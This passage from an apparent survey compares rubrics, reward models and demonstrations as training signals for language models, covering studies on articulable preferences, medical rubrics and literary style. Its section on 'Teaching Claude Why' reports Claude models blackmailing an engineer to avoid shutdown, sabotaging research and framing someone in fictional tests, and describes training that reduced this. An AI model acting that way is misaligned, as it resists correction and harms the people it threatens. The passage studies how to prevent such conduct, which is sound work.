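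A developer can also derive criteria from experts' work, as Cho and colleagues did, or from large records of people's preferences, and so rely less on what experts say about themselves. However the new criteria are produced, someone has to decide whether they are better than the old ones. In fields without a clear measure of success, this usually means asking experts which finished work they prefer and checking whether the rubric's scores match their choices. Yang and colleagues suggest testing new rubrics against their lawyers' choices. But those lawyers often chose the longer answer, so a new rubric could match their choices better simply by rewarding length.

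## How much of recorded human preference can be put into words

A developer who doubts how experts describe their own standards can start from records of what people chose. Spangher and colleagues used such records to measure the articulability gap in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

### Choices people had already made

The researchers collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged for their own reasons, along with 317 million of those judgements, and built 42 prediction tasks from them. Some tasks involve gatekeepers, who accept or reject each submission, as when a maintainer decides whether to add a proposed change to a program. Others involve curators, such as the editors of a news site's front page, who pick a few winners from a pool. The rest involve crowds, who upvote jokes, follow serial novels or cite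 papers. Crowds supply most of the judgements. Only about 16 million judgements are decisions, reviews or votes that were recorded individually, and the others come from vote and engagement counts.

People who know a researcher is watching may choose whatever they can most easily justify. Records of real choices avoid this problem, but they are noisy. A citation may reflect a topic's popularity, and a maintainer may reject good code because the project has other priorities.

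### Three predictors of the same choice

The simplest predictor uses programs alone. For a code change, one program counts the tests that failed before the change and pass after it. For a story, another estimates the shape of the plot from its paragraphs and the density of its verbs. The next predictor adds written criteria, which an LLM judge applies to the text. The judge might score a story on whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages, or a proof on whether every step follows from the one before. The last predictor, the full model, is a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B that learns directly from the texts and the choices. It uses the criteria scores only when they improve the result.

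As training signals, the programs correspond to RL with verifiable rewards, the written criteria to a rubric, and the full model to a reward model trained on human preferences. The study doesn't test demonstrations.

Spangher and colleagues measure each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen popular story higher than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two popular stories score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the predictor ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

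One task is to predict upvotes in r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Programs alone reach 0.609, programs with written criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulated share is the part of the full model's advantage over guessing that remains when only programs and written criteria are available:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 = 57%.

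The other 43%, or 0.127 in AUC, is the articulability gap. This would be an overestimate if the search had missed good criteria, making 0.665 too low, or if the full model had relied on clues unrelated to the quality of the stories, making 0.792 too high.

### Estimating the criteria nobody found

To find criteria, the researchers combined four existing methods. They showed a language model some texts with their outcomes and asked what might predict those outcomes. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into a few recurring features. A language model then read texts that shared a predictive feature and described what they had in common. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They implemented each candidate both as a program and as instructions to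 a judge, and revised the instructions until further changes stopped helping.

Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC for the stories from 0.607 to 0.665. The curve was levelling off towards 0.668, so more criteria of the same sort would add very little.

To estimate the value of criteria that the search never proposed, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species they haven't seen. If most of the animals in a new sample belong to known species, few species probably remain undiscovered. The estimate for criteria is

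G × μ / (1 − μ),

where G is the improvement from the latest round of searching and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. Suppose a round improves the AUC by 0.006 and 40% of its proposals are new. The missing criteria are then worth at most about 0.006 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.004. This assumes that the search tends to find valuable criteria first. When the researchers stopped earlier searches partway and checked the estimate against what came next, it held all 30 times.

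Only ten tasks have such an estimate, however, and on five of them the missing criteria could add more than 0.05. On one of those five, predicting which papers a machine-learning conference will select for special presentation, they could add as much as 0.086, which is more than the whole gap of 0.050. The method also provides little information about criteria that the search would never propose. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might name something that neither a language model nor an online guide would suggest.

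### Clues unrelated to quality

A full model can predict upvotes partly from things that few people would call good writing. Answers to a mathematics question may attract votes because they appear first on the page, and a joke may do well because of when its author posted it. The researchers looked for criteria that reflected such circumstances or were only correlated with something else, and had a language model flag others that seemed irrelevant to quality. They deleted some of these clues from the texts, and controlled for others by comparing only similar texts. For the rest, they estimated how much of a model's score the clues could predict and subtracted that amount.

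For the stories, subtracting 70 such clues lowers the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. The articulated share becomes

0.165 / 0.237 = 70%.

So a little over two fifths of the original gap overlaps with the suspect clues. Some of that overlap may still be real quality, since a longer story has more room to develop its characters. Alternatively, adding the suspect clues to the written criteria raises their AUC to about 0.69, for a share of 65%, and the full model still adds about 0.10. All three calculations leave a substantial gap for the stories.

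Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. Spangher and colleagues applied the subtraction to 13 tasks, and the full model still scored higher than the written criteria on only three. Two were predicting story upvotes and citations to academic papers. The third was predicting whether a government agency agreed with a public comment, where the lead was 0.568 to 0.563, too small to mean much. The researchers consider the other ten results uninformative, because the subtraction removes real quality and can lower a score by chance. Random clues accounted for much of the drop on three of the 13 tasks, but for no more than about a quarter on the rest. On conference acceptances, the suspect clues alone reached 0.690 and the written criteria reached 0.668, so the full model's advantage there may have little to do with taste.

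### Which fields and which judges

The table gives results for ten tasks before this subtraction. The last column is the articulated share, calculated as for the stories.

| What the model predicts | Who judged | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | Crowd | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations to papers | Crowd | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
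| Papers singled out by a conference | Curators | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Code changes accepted on GitHub | Gatekeepers | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | Crowd | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes for jokes | Crowd | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Public comments that an agency answered | Gatekeepers | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Press releases that news outlets covered | Gatekeepers | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
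| Programming answers that won a bounty | Curators | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |
| Stories placed prominently on news homepages | Curators | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

In an analysis of 19 tasks, the average gap was 39% of predictable preference in both academic peer review and creative writing. It was between 11% and 15% in mathematics, coding, public comments, press releases and humour. The gap also varied within fields. In coding, it was 28% for maintainers' decisions on whether to accept a change and about 8% for bounties and votes on answers to programming questions.

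That contrast fits a wider pattern. The average gap was 30% for compositions that people judge as a whole, such as papers and stories, and 13% for answers to a stated problem and similar responses to a specific need. Spangher and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. If it holds, it would help developers decide where a rubric is likely to be enough. The tutor's reply to the pupil who said 99 would probably count as an answer, since it responds to a specific mistake.

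Even when answers can be checked, correctness may not capture what people reward. In mathematics, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria about clear and complete reasoning predicted this better. Most of the answers may have been correct, in which case checking correctness would rarely distinguish between them.

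The share of predictable preference that written criteria captured also seems to depend on who judges. It was largest for curators and smallest for crowds. For academic papers, it was 64% when a conference singled papers out, 61% for ordinary acceptance and 58% for citations. Curators may have to defend their choices, which would favour reasons they can state. But their choices were also hard for any model to predict. For one annual list of the best very short fiction, the full model reached only 0.593 and the written criteria 0.605, so the lack of a gap may mean only that neither predictor had learned much.

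The gap also tended to grow with the number of people involved in a judgement (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks). The researchers connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but acknowledge that the correlation mostly repeats the difference between curators, gatekeepers and crowds. For crowds, the number of people involved is often what the model has to predict. The finding is therefore compatible with Collins's idea but gives it little separate support.

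### The surprise about humour

Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but their paper is inconsistent about what they found. The abstract names only peer review and creative writing as having the largest gaps. The introduction groups humour with those two as fields where 61–85% of preference is articulable, then calls humour "highly articulable" a few lines later. The detailed results support the second description, with a typical articulated share of 85% in humour, about the same as in coding. The introduction seems to group humour with the other two fields because 85% is the top of that wide range.

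Written criteria have an unusually large advantage over programs in capturing preferences about humour. Programs capture only 30% of what is predictable in a typical humour task. A developer who trained a model on programmed checks alone would miss most of what makes a joke popular, but could recover much of it with written criteria. One of the best criteria for jokes concerns misdirection followed by a reveal, a familiar comic technique. The best is "virality/shareability", with an AUC of 0.613, but using it is close to asking the judge whether people will like the joke. Its success may therefore reflect what the judge already knows about jokes more than anything explained in the criterion.

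### Other explanations for the gap

For the stories, the levelling-off at 144 criteria counts against the simplest explanation, that there were too few criteria. Another possible explanation is that the criteria were badly worded or the judge was too weak. Spangher and colleagues estimate that perfecting the wording for each judge would add at most 0.05 and that an ideal judge would change the result by at most 0.031. Both amounts are well below the 0.127 gap for the stories. However, several gaps in the table are smaller than 0.05, so better wording might close them if it helped as much in those cases.

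The method of combining the scores could also be at fault, since a good story might need tension only when it lacks jokes. The researchers tried several kinds of model that can learn such interactions, but none predicted the choices better. They then split the full model's score into the part that the criteria could reproduce and the remainder. Adding the remainder to the criteria raised the AUC for the stories from 0.665 to 0.773. The full model was therefore using information in the texts that the criteria didn't cover.

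The last explanations concern the data and the models' earlier training. The frequency of a field's phrases, such as "flash fiction", in the text that language models learn from didn't predict the gaps, and the gap didn't shrink for texts written after Llama's original training ended. Mixing communities with opposite tastes could also make one set of criteria look inadequate, but in eight tasks, writing separate criteria for identifiable groups didn't close the gap. Separating communities mattered much more for predicting which posts moderators would remove, because pooling forums can make each forum's clear rules look tacit. Criteria applied across four long-form Reddit forums reached an AUC of only 0.606, but within r/books, one of the four, they reached 0.837.

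For citations, part of the gap comes from knowledge of other papers. Giving the written-criteria model the outcomes of the most similar papers in its training data closed 46% of the gap, although it added no new criterion. A judge who reads one paper at a time can't know that its topic has become fashionable, while the full model was trained on thousands of papers together with their later success. A developer could supply at least some of this knowledge, which some people would call a feel for the field, by letting the judge look up similar papers. The same method didn't narrow the gap for jokes, and narrowed it only a little for stories.

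Two people described what the highest-gap texts had in common, to find out what else the gap contained. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. These qualities all have ordinary names, so the difficulty seems to be describing them precisely enough for a judge to recognise them. The researchers tried to turn these and other descriptions of the gap into criteria, but never closed more than 0.025 of it.

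None of this proves that the gap is tacit knowledge. The paper is a preprint, covers only text and relies on one training run per task. A larger full model might widen the gaps, since on two tasks the full model was still improving as the researchers added data. The shares describe only what this model can predict. For one conference, the average recommendation of a random half of a paper's reviewers predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because reviewers' recommendations help decide the outcome, but it suggests how much the study may leave unmeasured.

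### Articulable to whom?

How much a written criterion conveys depends on the judge applying it. "The joke turns on misdirection" is of little use to a program that counts words, but much more useful to a language model trained on millions of jokes. In one test on mathematics answers, Spangher and colleagues gave the same criteria to judges of different ability. The weakest judge's scores carried 0.037 bits of information about each outcome, while those from the study's main judge carried 0.078, more than twice as much. The articulated share of preference therefore depends partly on the judge used to measure it.

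People also differ in how they apply written rules. The paper cites research in which food-safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same code to identical conditions. Extra rules did not reduce the disagreement, but reviewing one another's work did, because the inspectors learned from colleagues how to apply the code.

This is encouraging for advocates of rubrics, because a short criterion can draw on everything a capable judge has already learned, and better judges may narrow the gap without better rubrics. But it also weakens their argument that rubrics are easier to inspect. A developer can read "shareable" in a rubric and still not know what the judge will reward, so a criterion that relies heavily on the judge's interpretation is hardly easier to inspect than a reward model.

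### What gets lost when written criteria choose

An AUC describes how well a model ranks texts in general, but a developer often needs the best of a few candidates. So the researchers took real groups of texts, such as the answers to one question, and measured how often each model's top choice was one that people had chosen. The full model was right more often in 13 of 16 tasks. Its lead was 17.1 percentage points for citations and 6.1 for story upvotes. When the two models picked different papers, the full model's pick was the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the other model's.

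In mathematics, the gap in AUC was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but choosing by written criteria lost 6.8 points for accepted answers and only 1.4 for votes. When candidates are close in quality, a slight scoring error can change which one is chosen.

Spangher and colleagues then used the written-criteria model and the full model to rank a mix of human and machine-written responses. For each prompt, they generated 18 responses using three families of language models and six sets of instructions, and added real human responses. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the written-criteria model's ranking. The written-criteria model's top-ranked response was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking, only a little above the 50th percentile expected from a random pick.

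For a prompt to write a story about a necromancer, the written-criteria model ranked highest a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of the scene was dialogue, and it had full marks for rising tension and a satisfying payoff but none for voice. The full model ranked highest a first-person account without dialogue, which had full marks for voice but none for tension or payoff. Each model ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22. The models differed in the same way across 7,236 generated stories, with the full model giving more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

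The researchers conclude that selecting for written criteria loses unstated preference. The experiment supports this only in part. Nobody asked people which of the generated stories they liked, so the full model may have been wrong about the necromancer. The full model can also learn from the criteria scores, while the written-criteria model has no access to whatever else the full model has learned, so some asymmetry was likely from the start. Picking the best of about 20 texts is also much milder than RL, in which a policy can change its writing to raise its score. Spangher and colleagues leave testing with RL to future work.

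### Compressing comparisons into principles

Other researchers have tried to put into words the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) treats this as a search for a constitution, meaning a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct people's choices. If p₀ stands for the original choices and p(c) for those the model makes when it follows the list c, the aim is to find

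c* = argmax agreement(p₀, p(c)), with at most n principles in c.

Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two sets of choices match. A language model first proposes principles that might explain the choices. A second model groups similar principles, and the method keeps one from each group. It then tests these on the data and discards those that do badly.

A developer who reads the resulting constitution may discover that raters rewarded something unintended. But the constitution's rate of agreement with the raters doesn't by itself show how much of their preference it has missed. Suppose it reproduces 70% of choices between two responses, where guessing would reproduce 50%. If the best possible model could predict only 75%, the constitution has captured (70 − 50)/(75 − 50) = 80% of what is predictable beyond chance. If the best model could predict 90%, the constitution has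 captured half.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tests how well features that can be described in words predict people's choices in seven collections of comparisons. For each pair of answers, a sparse autoencoder breaks the difference between their numerical representations into 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". A simple statistical model then predicts the choice from the features. Its average AUC is 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Since chance gives an AUC of 0.5, the features achieve 0.172/0.266 = 65% of the reward model's gain over chance. Movva and colleagues report 67%, presumably because they average each collection's share.

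Movva and colleagues' figure of 67% measures something different from Spangher and colleagues' shares for individual tasks, though it falls within the range of 57% to 95% where most of those shares lie. Movva and colleagues predict choices from the numerical strength of each feature, without asking a judge to apply its description. When a judge did apply the descriptions, its verdicts had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the features' values, an average that includes poorly described features. Someone with only the descriptions would probably recover less than 67%.

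However, much of the missing third may come from the numerical representations rather than the limits of language. The features kept 84% of the predictive advantage of the representations they came from, which suggests that roughly two thirds of the shortfall against the reward model arose before the method reduced the representations to features. Better representations might lead to better features, and then to better descriptions.

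The studies agree more clearly that a few criteria capture most of what a long list captures. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six collections of comparisons. For the r/WritingPrompts stories, 8 criteria improved on guessing by about 65% as much as 144 criteria did. A developer can therefore capture much of the signal with a short rubric, and each further criterion adds less.

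However, principles and features don't capture all the same preferences. Movva and colleagues took the top ten from each method on each of five collections and tested which predicted people's choices after allowing for length. Of the 50 from each method, 43 of their features predicted choices, compared with 28 principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. When they tested both sets together, 34 features and 21 principles still contributed separately to the prediction. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods, but it suggests that either list alone would understate what people can put into words.

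The features also show why a principle that fits one group of raters may fail for another. Reddit users tended to reward flippant jokes, while raters in a collection from Anthropic marked them down. In another collection, people strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A rubric that recommends lists would suit most of these raters but consistently annoy the rest. A reward model that gives each answer one score has the same problem.

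Some of what people prefer is also better left out of training. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the other chatbot had complied with a harmful request. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and overall performance on other skills didn't suffer. They could make this correction because they had a description of what the raters were rewarding.

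## Direct comparisons of training on examples and training on criteria

A direct way to compare demonstrations with rubrics is to train one model to copy an expert's work and another on criteria that carry the same expertise. Gunjal and colleagues ran such a test in medicine, and the model trained on rubrics clearly did better. In literary writing, readers preferred writing from models trained on an author's books to writing from models given only a description of the style and some samples. The two experiments compared different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

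### Six ways to use medical expertise

Gunjal and colleagues trained six models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and held back another 1,000 for testing. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one model to reproduce expert answers. They trained the other five with RL, using GPT-4o-mini to score the responses, and varied the information it was given for scoring.

| Training method | Score on the held-out conversations |
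|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge with nothing to consult | 23.9% |
| RL, judge with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, judge with a rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, judge with a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| RL, judge with a rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

A model trained to copy expert answers scored 20.4%. Models trained on a judge's scores of their own attempts did better, reaching 31.7% when the judge compared the attempts with reference answers and 35.9% when it used criteria derived from those answers. The switch from copying answers to scoring attempts therefore accounted for 11.3 of the 15.5 points between the worst and best models, and the switch from reference answers to criteria added only 4.2. Scoring attempts produced a better model than copying expert answers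 even when the judge had neither reference answers nor criteria.

The weakest rubric method that Gunjal and colleagues tested beat the judge with the reference answer by only 0.3 points, which doesn't support their claim that it did significantly better. That rubric method and the reference answer each improved on the unaided judge by about 8 points. Rubrics written from reference answers combine both aids, but they improved on it by 12 points rather than 16, so the benefits partly overlap. A rubric written without a reference answer contains only information already in the language model that wrote it, so its main benefit may be to make a weak judge check specific points. Results with other judges fit this explanation. Trained models scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when the judge had a rubric and between 0.220 and 0.254 when it didn't, and one of the smallest judges gained the most.

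HealthBench's reliance on written criteria favours rubrics here too, since an expert's short, correct answer could lose marks for points the expert left out on purpose. GPT-4o-mini marked the test and had also been the judge in training, so the five RL models had been trained on their marker's judgements and the fine-tuned model hadn't. The bias probably doesn't fully explain the result, since the human-written rubrics most resembled the test's own criteria and still didn't produce the best score. The researchers also ran a multiple-choice science test, which needs no rubric. Training with rubrics beat training with an unaided judge by up to 7% in relative terms, but the baselines they describe for that test don't include a model trained to copy expert answers.

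The best rubrics in the table were derived from example answers. Criteria that a language model extracted from these answers worked about as well as criteria written by people. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore pay doctors to answer questions, which they do every day, and have a model turn their answers into rubrics. The policy would then learn from rubrics based on expert demonstrations.

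### A rubric in the prompt

A rubric can also guide a model directly, without a judge. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small models questions from the RubricHub collection, with and without each question's rubric in the prompt. Including the rubric raised scores by 43 to 46 percentage points in medicine and by 31 to 35 in science. One 7-billion-parameter model went from 33% to 78% on the medical questions.

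Part of this jump is trivial, because the rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question includes the recommended dose and a model that reads it can repeat the number. Still, the jump shows that these models can write answers that score much higher on the rubric when they are told what to include.

Users don't supply rubrics with their questions, so Rezaei and colleagues tried to train the improvement into the model. They used self-distillation, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with demonstrations, but gave the teacher copy a rubric instead of an expert's answer. At each token of the student's response, training reduces the distance between the student's probabilities S and the teacher's probabilities T:

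D = ½ Σ S log(S / M) + ½ Σ T log(T / M), where M = (S + T) / 2.

Each sum covers all the possible next tokens, and the researchers also clip the result. Suppose the tutor model has only two ways to continue. The student would announce the answer 30% of the time, and the teacher copy, which is given a criterion against doing so, would announce it 3% of the time. The distance between them is 0.075. It falls to 0.011 when the student announces the answer only 10% of the time, and to zero when the two copies' probabilities match. This method gives guidance at every token, whereas a judge gives one score to the whole response.

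After self-distillation, the student answered without a rubric and scored an average of 6.1 points higher than before on the medical tests and 4.9 points higher on the science tests. RL with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, and Rezaei and colleagues treat the two methods' results as a tie. RL needed about a million calls to the judge for the medical questions, while self-distillation needed none. With a stronger judge, RL matched self-distillation on the medical questions and scored higher on the science questions, 39.2% to 35.9%.

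Rezaei and colleagues estimate that the student kept only a small part of the improvement from putting the rubric in the prompt, about 20% in medicine and 11% in science. These figures are rough, because the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.0% on medical questions when they measured the effect of the prompt and 19.9% when they measured the effect of training. A low share is understandable, because a rubric for one patient's dose doesn't give the right dose for the next patient, so only the more general lessons can carry over.

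The researchers also tried giving the teacher a reference answer instead of the rubric, but it helped less. The two sizes of student reached 27.4% and 36.8% when the teacher had the rubric, and 25.3% and 34.0% when it had the reference answer. Repeated runs of one configuration varied by only about 0.4 points, so the difference is probably real.

But the same model, not an expert, had written those reference answers, with the rubric in its prompt. Each answer was one attempt to satisfy the criteria, so it could easily miss some, and it added nothing that wasn't already in the rubric or the model. A doctor's answer might include a precaution that isn't in the rubric. A fairer test would give one copy of the teacher a doctor's answer and another copy a rubric for the same question, then ask other doctors which student gave better advice.

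The grading again favours the rubric, since another language model, GPT-5.4, marked every response against criteria. In one medical run, both methods improved the model's rubric scores but also increased the number of false claims per response, according to an audit in which a language model extracted and checked the factual claims in 300 sets of responses. RL with a judge raised the number of claims per response from 15.8 to 38.4 and the false share from 30.5% to 45.1%, so the average number of false claims rose from about 5 to about 17. Self-distillation raised it to about 9. Rezaei and colleagues treat the audit as supporting evidence only, because the language model that checked the claims can also be wrong.

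### Writing like a particular author

Literary style is a good test for demonstrations because critics have described famous styles at length, yet few readers of the criticism can reproduce them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked language models and 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of at most 450 words.

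The writers and the models received the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of the passage they had to write. Doctoral students in English literature chose the excerpts and wrote the descriptions. The description for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie mentions Igbo phrases followed by English translations, exaggerated attitudes that bring out cultural contrasts, and irony and anecdote used to make a point. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from this prompt with no further training.

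The researchers also bought 30 living authors' complete works and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. They left the passage that the model would later have to imitate out of the training data.

The 28 writers also served as trained readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers. None of the readers knew which excerpts were written by AI. They compared a human excerpt with an AI one and chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer in style to the author's original, which they could see for that comparison. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt.

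| Question and readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, trained readers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |
| Better written, trained readers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, general readers | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the probabilities for the fine-tuned models directly. Those for the prompted models follow from their odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI's excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the probability of choosing the AI's, then

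odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]².

The odds ratio for trained readers' judgements of quality was 0.13, which converts to a 27% probability of choosing the AI's excerpt. The researchers call this an eightfold preference for human writing, but readers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI's. The same conversion gives the 58% in the table a margin of error from 52% to 63%, so trained readers' preference for the fine-tuned models' prose was real but modest. Their preference on style was much stronger.

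Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyse the same experiment with 131 general readers and count majority votes. A majority of trained readers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs against prompted models, and the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs against fine-tuned models. These figures look more extreme than those for individual votes, partly because a majority vote magnifies a consistent preference.

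In explaining their choices, general readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while trained readers pointed to the narrator's voice, specific images and places where a text explained too much. One general reader of a David Foster Wallace imitation asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", though Wallace is known for long sentences. General readers' preference for prompted prose is therefore weak evidence of whether the models had captured an author's style. Trained readers also agreed with one another far more than general readers did.

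### Twenty excerpts or a shelf of books

Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models had demonstrations, so the reversal doesn't show that demonstrations taught the models something a written description couldn't. The prompted models had 20 excerpts. The fine-tuned models had many more, since fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average, according to Chakrabarty and Dhillon. The reversal could be due to the number of examples, or to training on them instead of reading them in a prompt.

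Chakrabarty and colleagues found practically no correlation between the amount of an author's text used for fine-tuning and the improvement over prompting. One author had published two suitable books and another 22, and the reported costs imply that training used between about 0.9 million and 11 million tokens per author. Fine-tuning improved on prompting for 29 of the 30 authors on style and 24 on quality, so the improvement doesn't depend on a few authors who are easy to imitate.

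This rules out a steady benefit from adding more text as the explanation for the result, but the amount of text may still play a smaller role. Even two books contain far more writing than 20 excerpts, and the benefit may level off somewhere in between. Fine-tuning a model on only the 20 excerpts would show whether the form of training matters by itself. Giving a prompted model two whole books would show whether more text helps without fine-tuning.

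Fine-tuning may also have helped by removing writing habits that the models acquired when they were trained as chatbots. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers tended to reject prompted excerpts that the detector scored as more machine-like, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that tendency. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer had a measurable effect. Training on any good novelist might remove many clichés, so some of the gain in quality may have little to do with a particular author's unstated standards.

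Other features of the set-up favoured the fine-tuned models. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned models' excerpts, and they describe no such step for the prompted models. They also generated a new excerpt when a fine-tuned model left out required content. The human writers worked from the prompt, while the fine-tuned models that beat them had trained on the author's complete works. The writers might have done better if they had just reread those works.

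The experiment also lacks a model trained on written criteria. The prompted models were given a description of the style but were not trained to follow it. In the medical experiment, criteria were most useful for rewarding repeated attempts. A model could be trained to imitate Adichie in the same way, with a judge scoring each attempt against the doctoral students' notes. The literary result therefore shows that fine-tuning on many examples works better than prompting with a few examples and a description, but not that training on examples works better than training on a rubric.

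Differences between the tasks may explain the rest. A writer's rhythm and vocabulary recur on nearly every page, so a model can apply what it learns from one passage to the next. The right dose for one patient appears in few other medical answers, so a model that copies 3,500 of them may learn how doctors write without learning what to recommend in a new case. The grading also differs, since a medical rubric counts the points an answer covers, while a reader comparing two passages responds to the whole. Swapping the tests would separate the effect of the task from that of the grading. Doctors would choose blind between medical answers, and trained readers would judge stories from a model that had practised against a rubric.

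### Good conduct from examples and from reasons

Developers can't demonstrate good behavior in every situation an AI system will meet, so it matters how training carries over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic after finding that the company's Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on their main test, which averaged results from three such scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

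The researchers first tried plain examples. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. The transcripts seem to have been ordinary responses from the model itself, which would help explain why the rate didn't fall further. Claude already resisted most of the time, so it had little to learn from its own successes.

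Next, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the example responses, then removed the instructions before training. The new responses showed the same decision as those in the first round, but they also gave reasons for it and tended to discuss the ethical problem and the assistant's values openly. With the best version of these instructions, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

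Both data sets closely resembled the test, so a low score could mean that Claude had learned to recognise a certain kind of trap. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The assistant gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants the model to have. This set worked as well as the larger collection of dilemmas, with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained on it also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour.

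Most of the benefit depended on the final step in making the examples, in which Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, close to where it had started. The best examples were therefore made using written principles, whereas the medical experiment got its best criteria from example answers. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, such as making them clearer or more careful, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

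Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the principles through documents instead of conversations. The documents, all written by language models, discussed the constitution or told stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Training on a large enough collection of them reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not resemble the test. The model also learned the contents of the constitution better from the documents than from the same information written as questions and answers. The researchers conclude that combining principles with demonstrations works best. All of this evidence comes from a company testing its own models, mostly in scenarios it designed.

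Examples can also make written rules easier to apply. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about detailed safety rules before it answers. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares such rules to statutes and proposes adding the equivalent of court precedents, cases that show correct and incorrect behaviour in particular situations. Training with RL on reasoning about these cases made models less harmful and less likely to refuse innocent requests. The researchers conclude that varied cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules. For example, a rule against helping with break-ins doesn't settle what to tell someone locked out of their own house, but a few decided cases would show when helping is acceptable.

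*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a model to work with principles it has never seen. During training, the model practises reasoning about sets of principles in its prompt, and a judge model assesses the results. Afterwards, a developer can supply new principles, such as a profession's code of ethics. The trained models followed new principles better than models that only received them as instructions, and committed fewer serious violations. The advantage held in finance and medicine, which weren't part of the training, and also against traditional constitutional AI. However, these models could read the new principles as they answered, whereas Kutasov and colleagues removed the extra instructions before training so that Claude would learn to behave well without them.

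## Why demonstrations usually come first and scoring second

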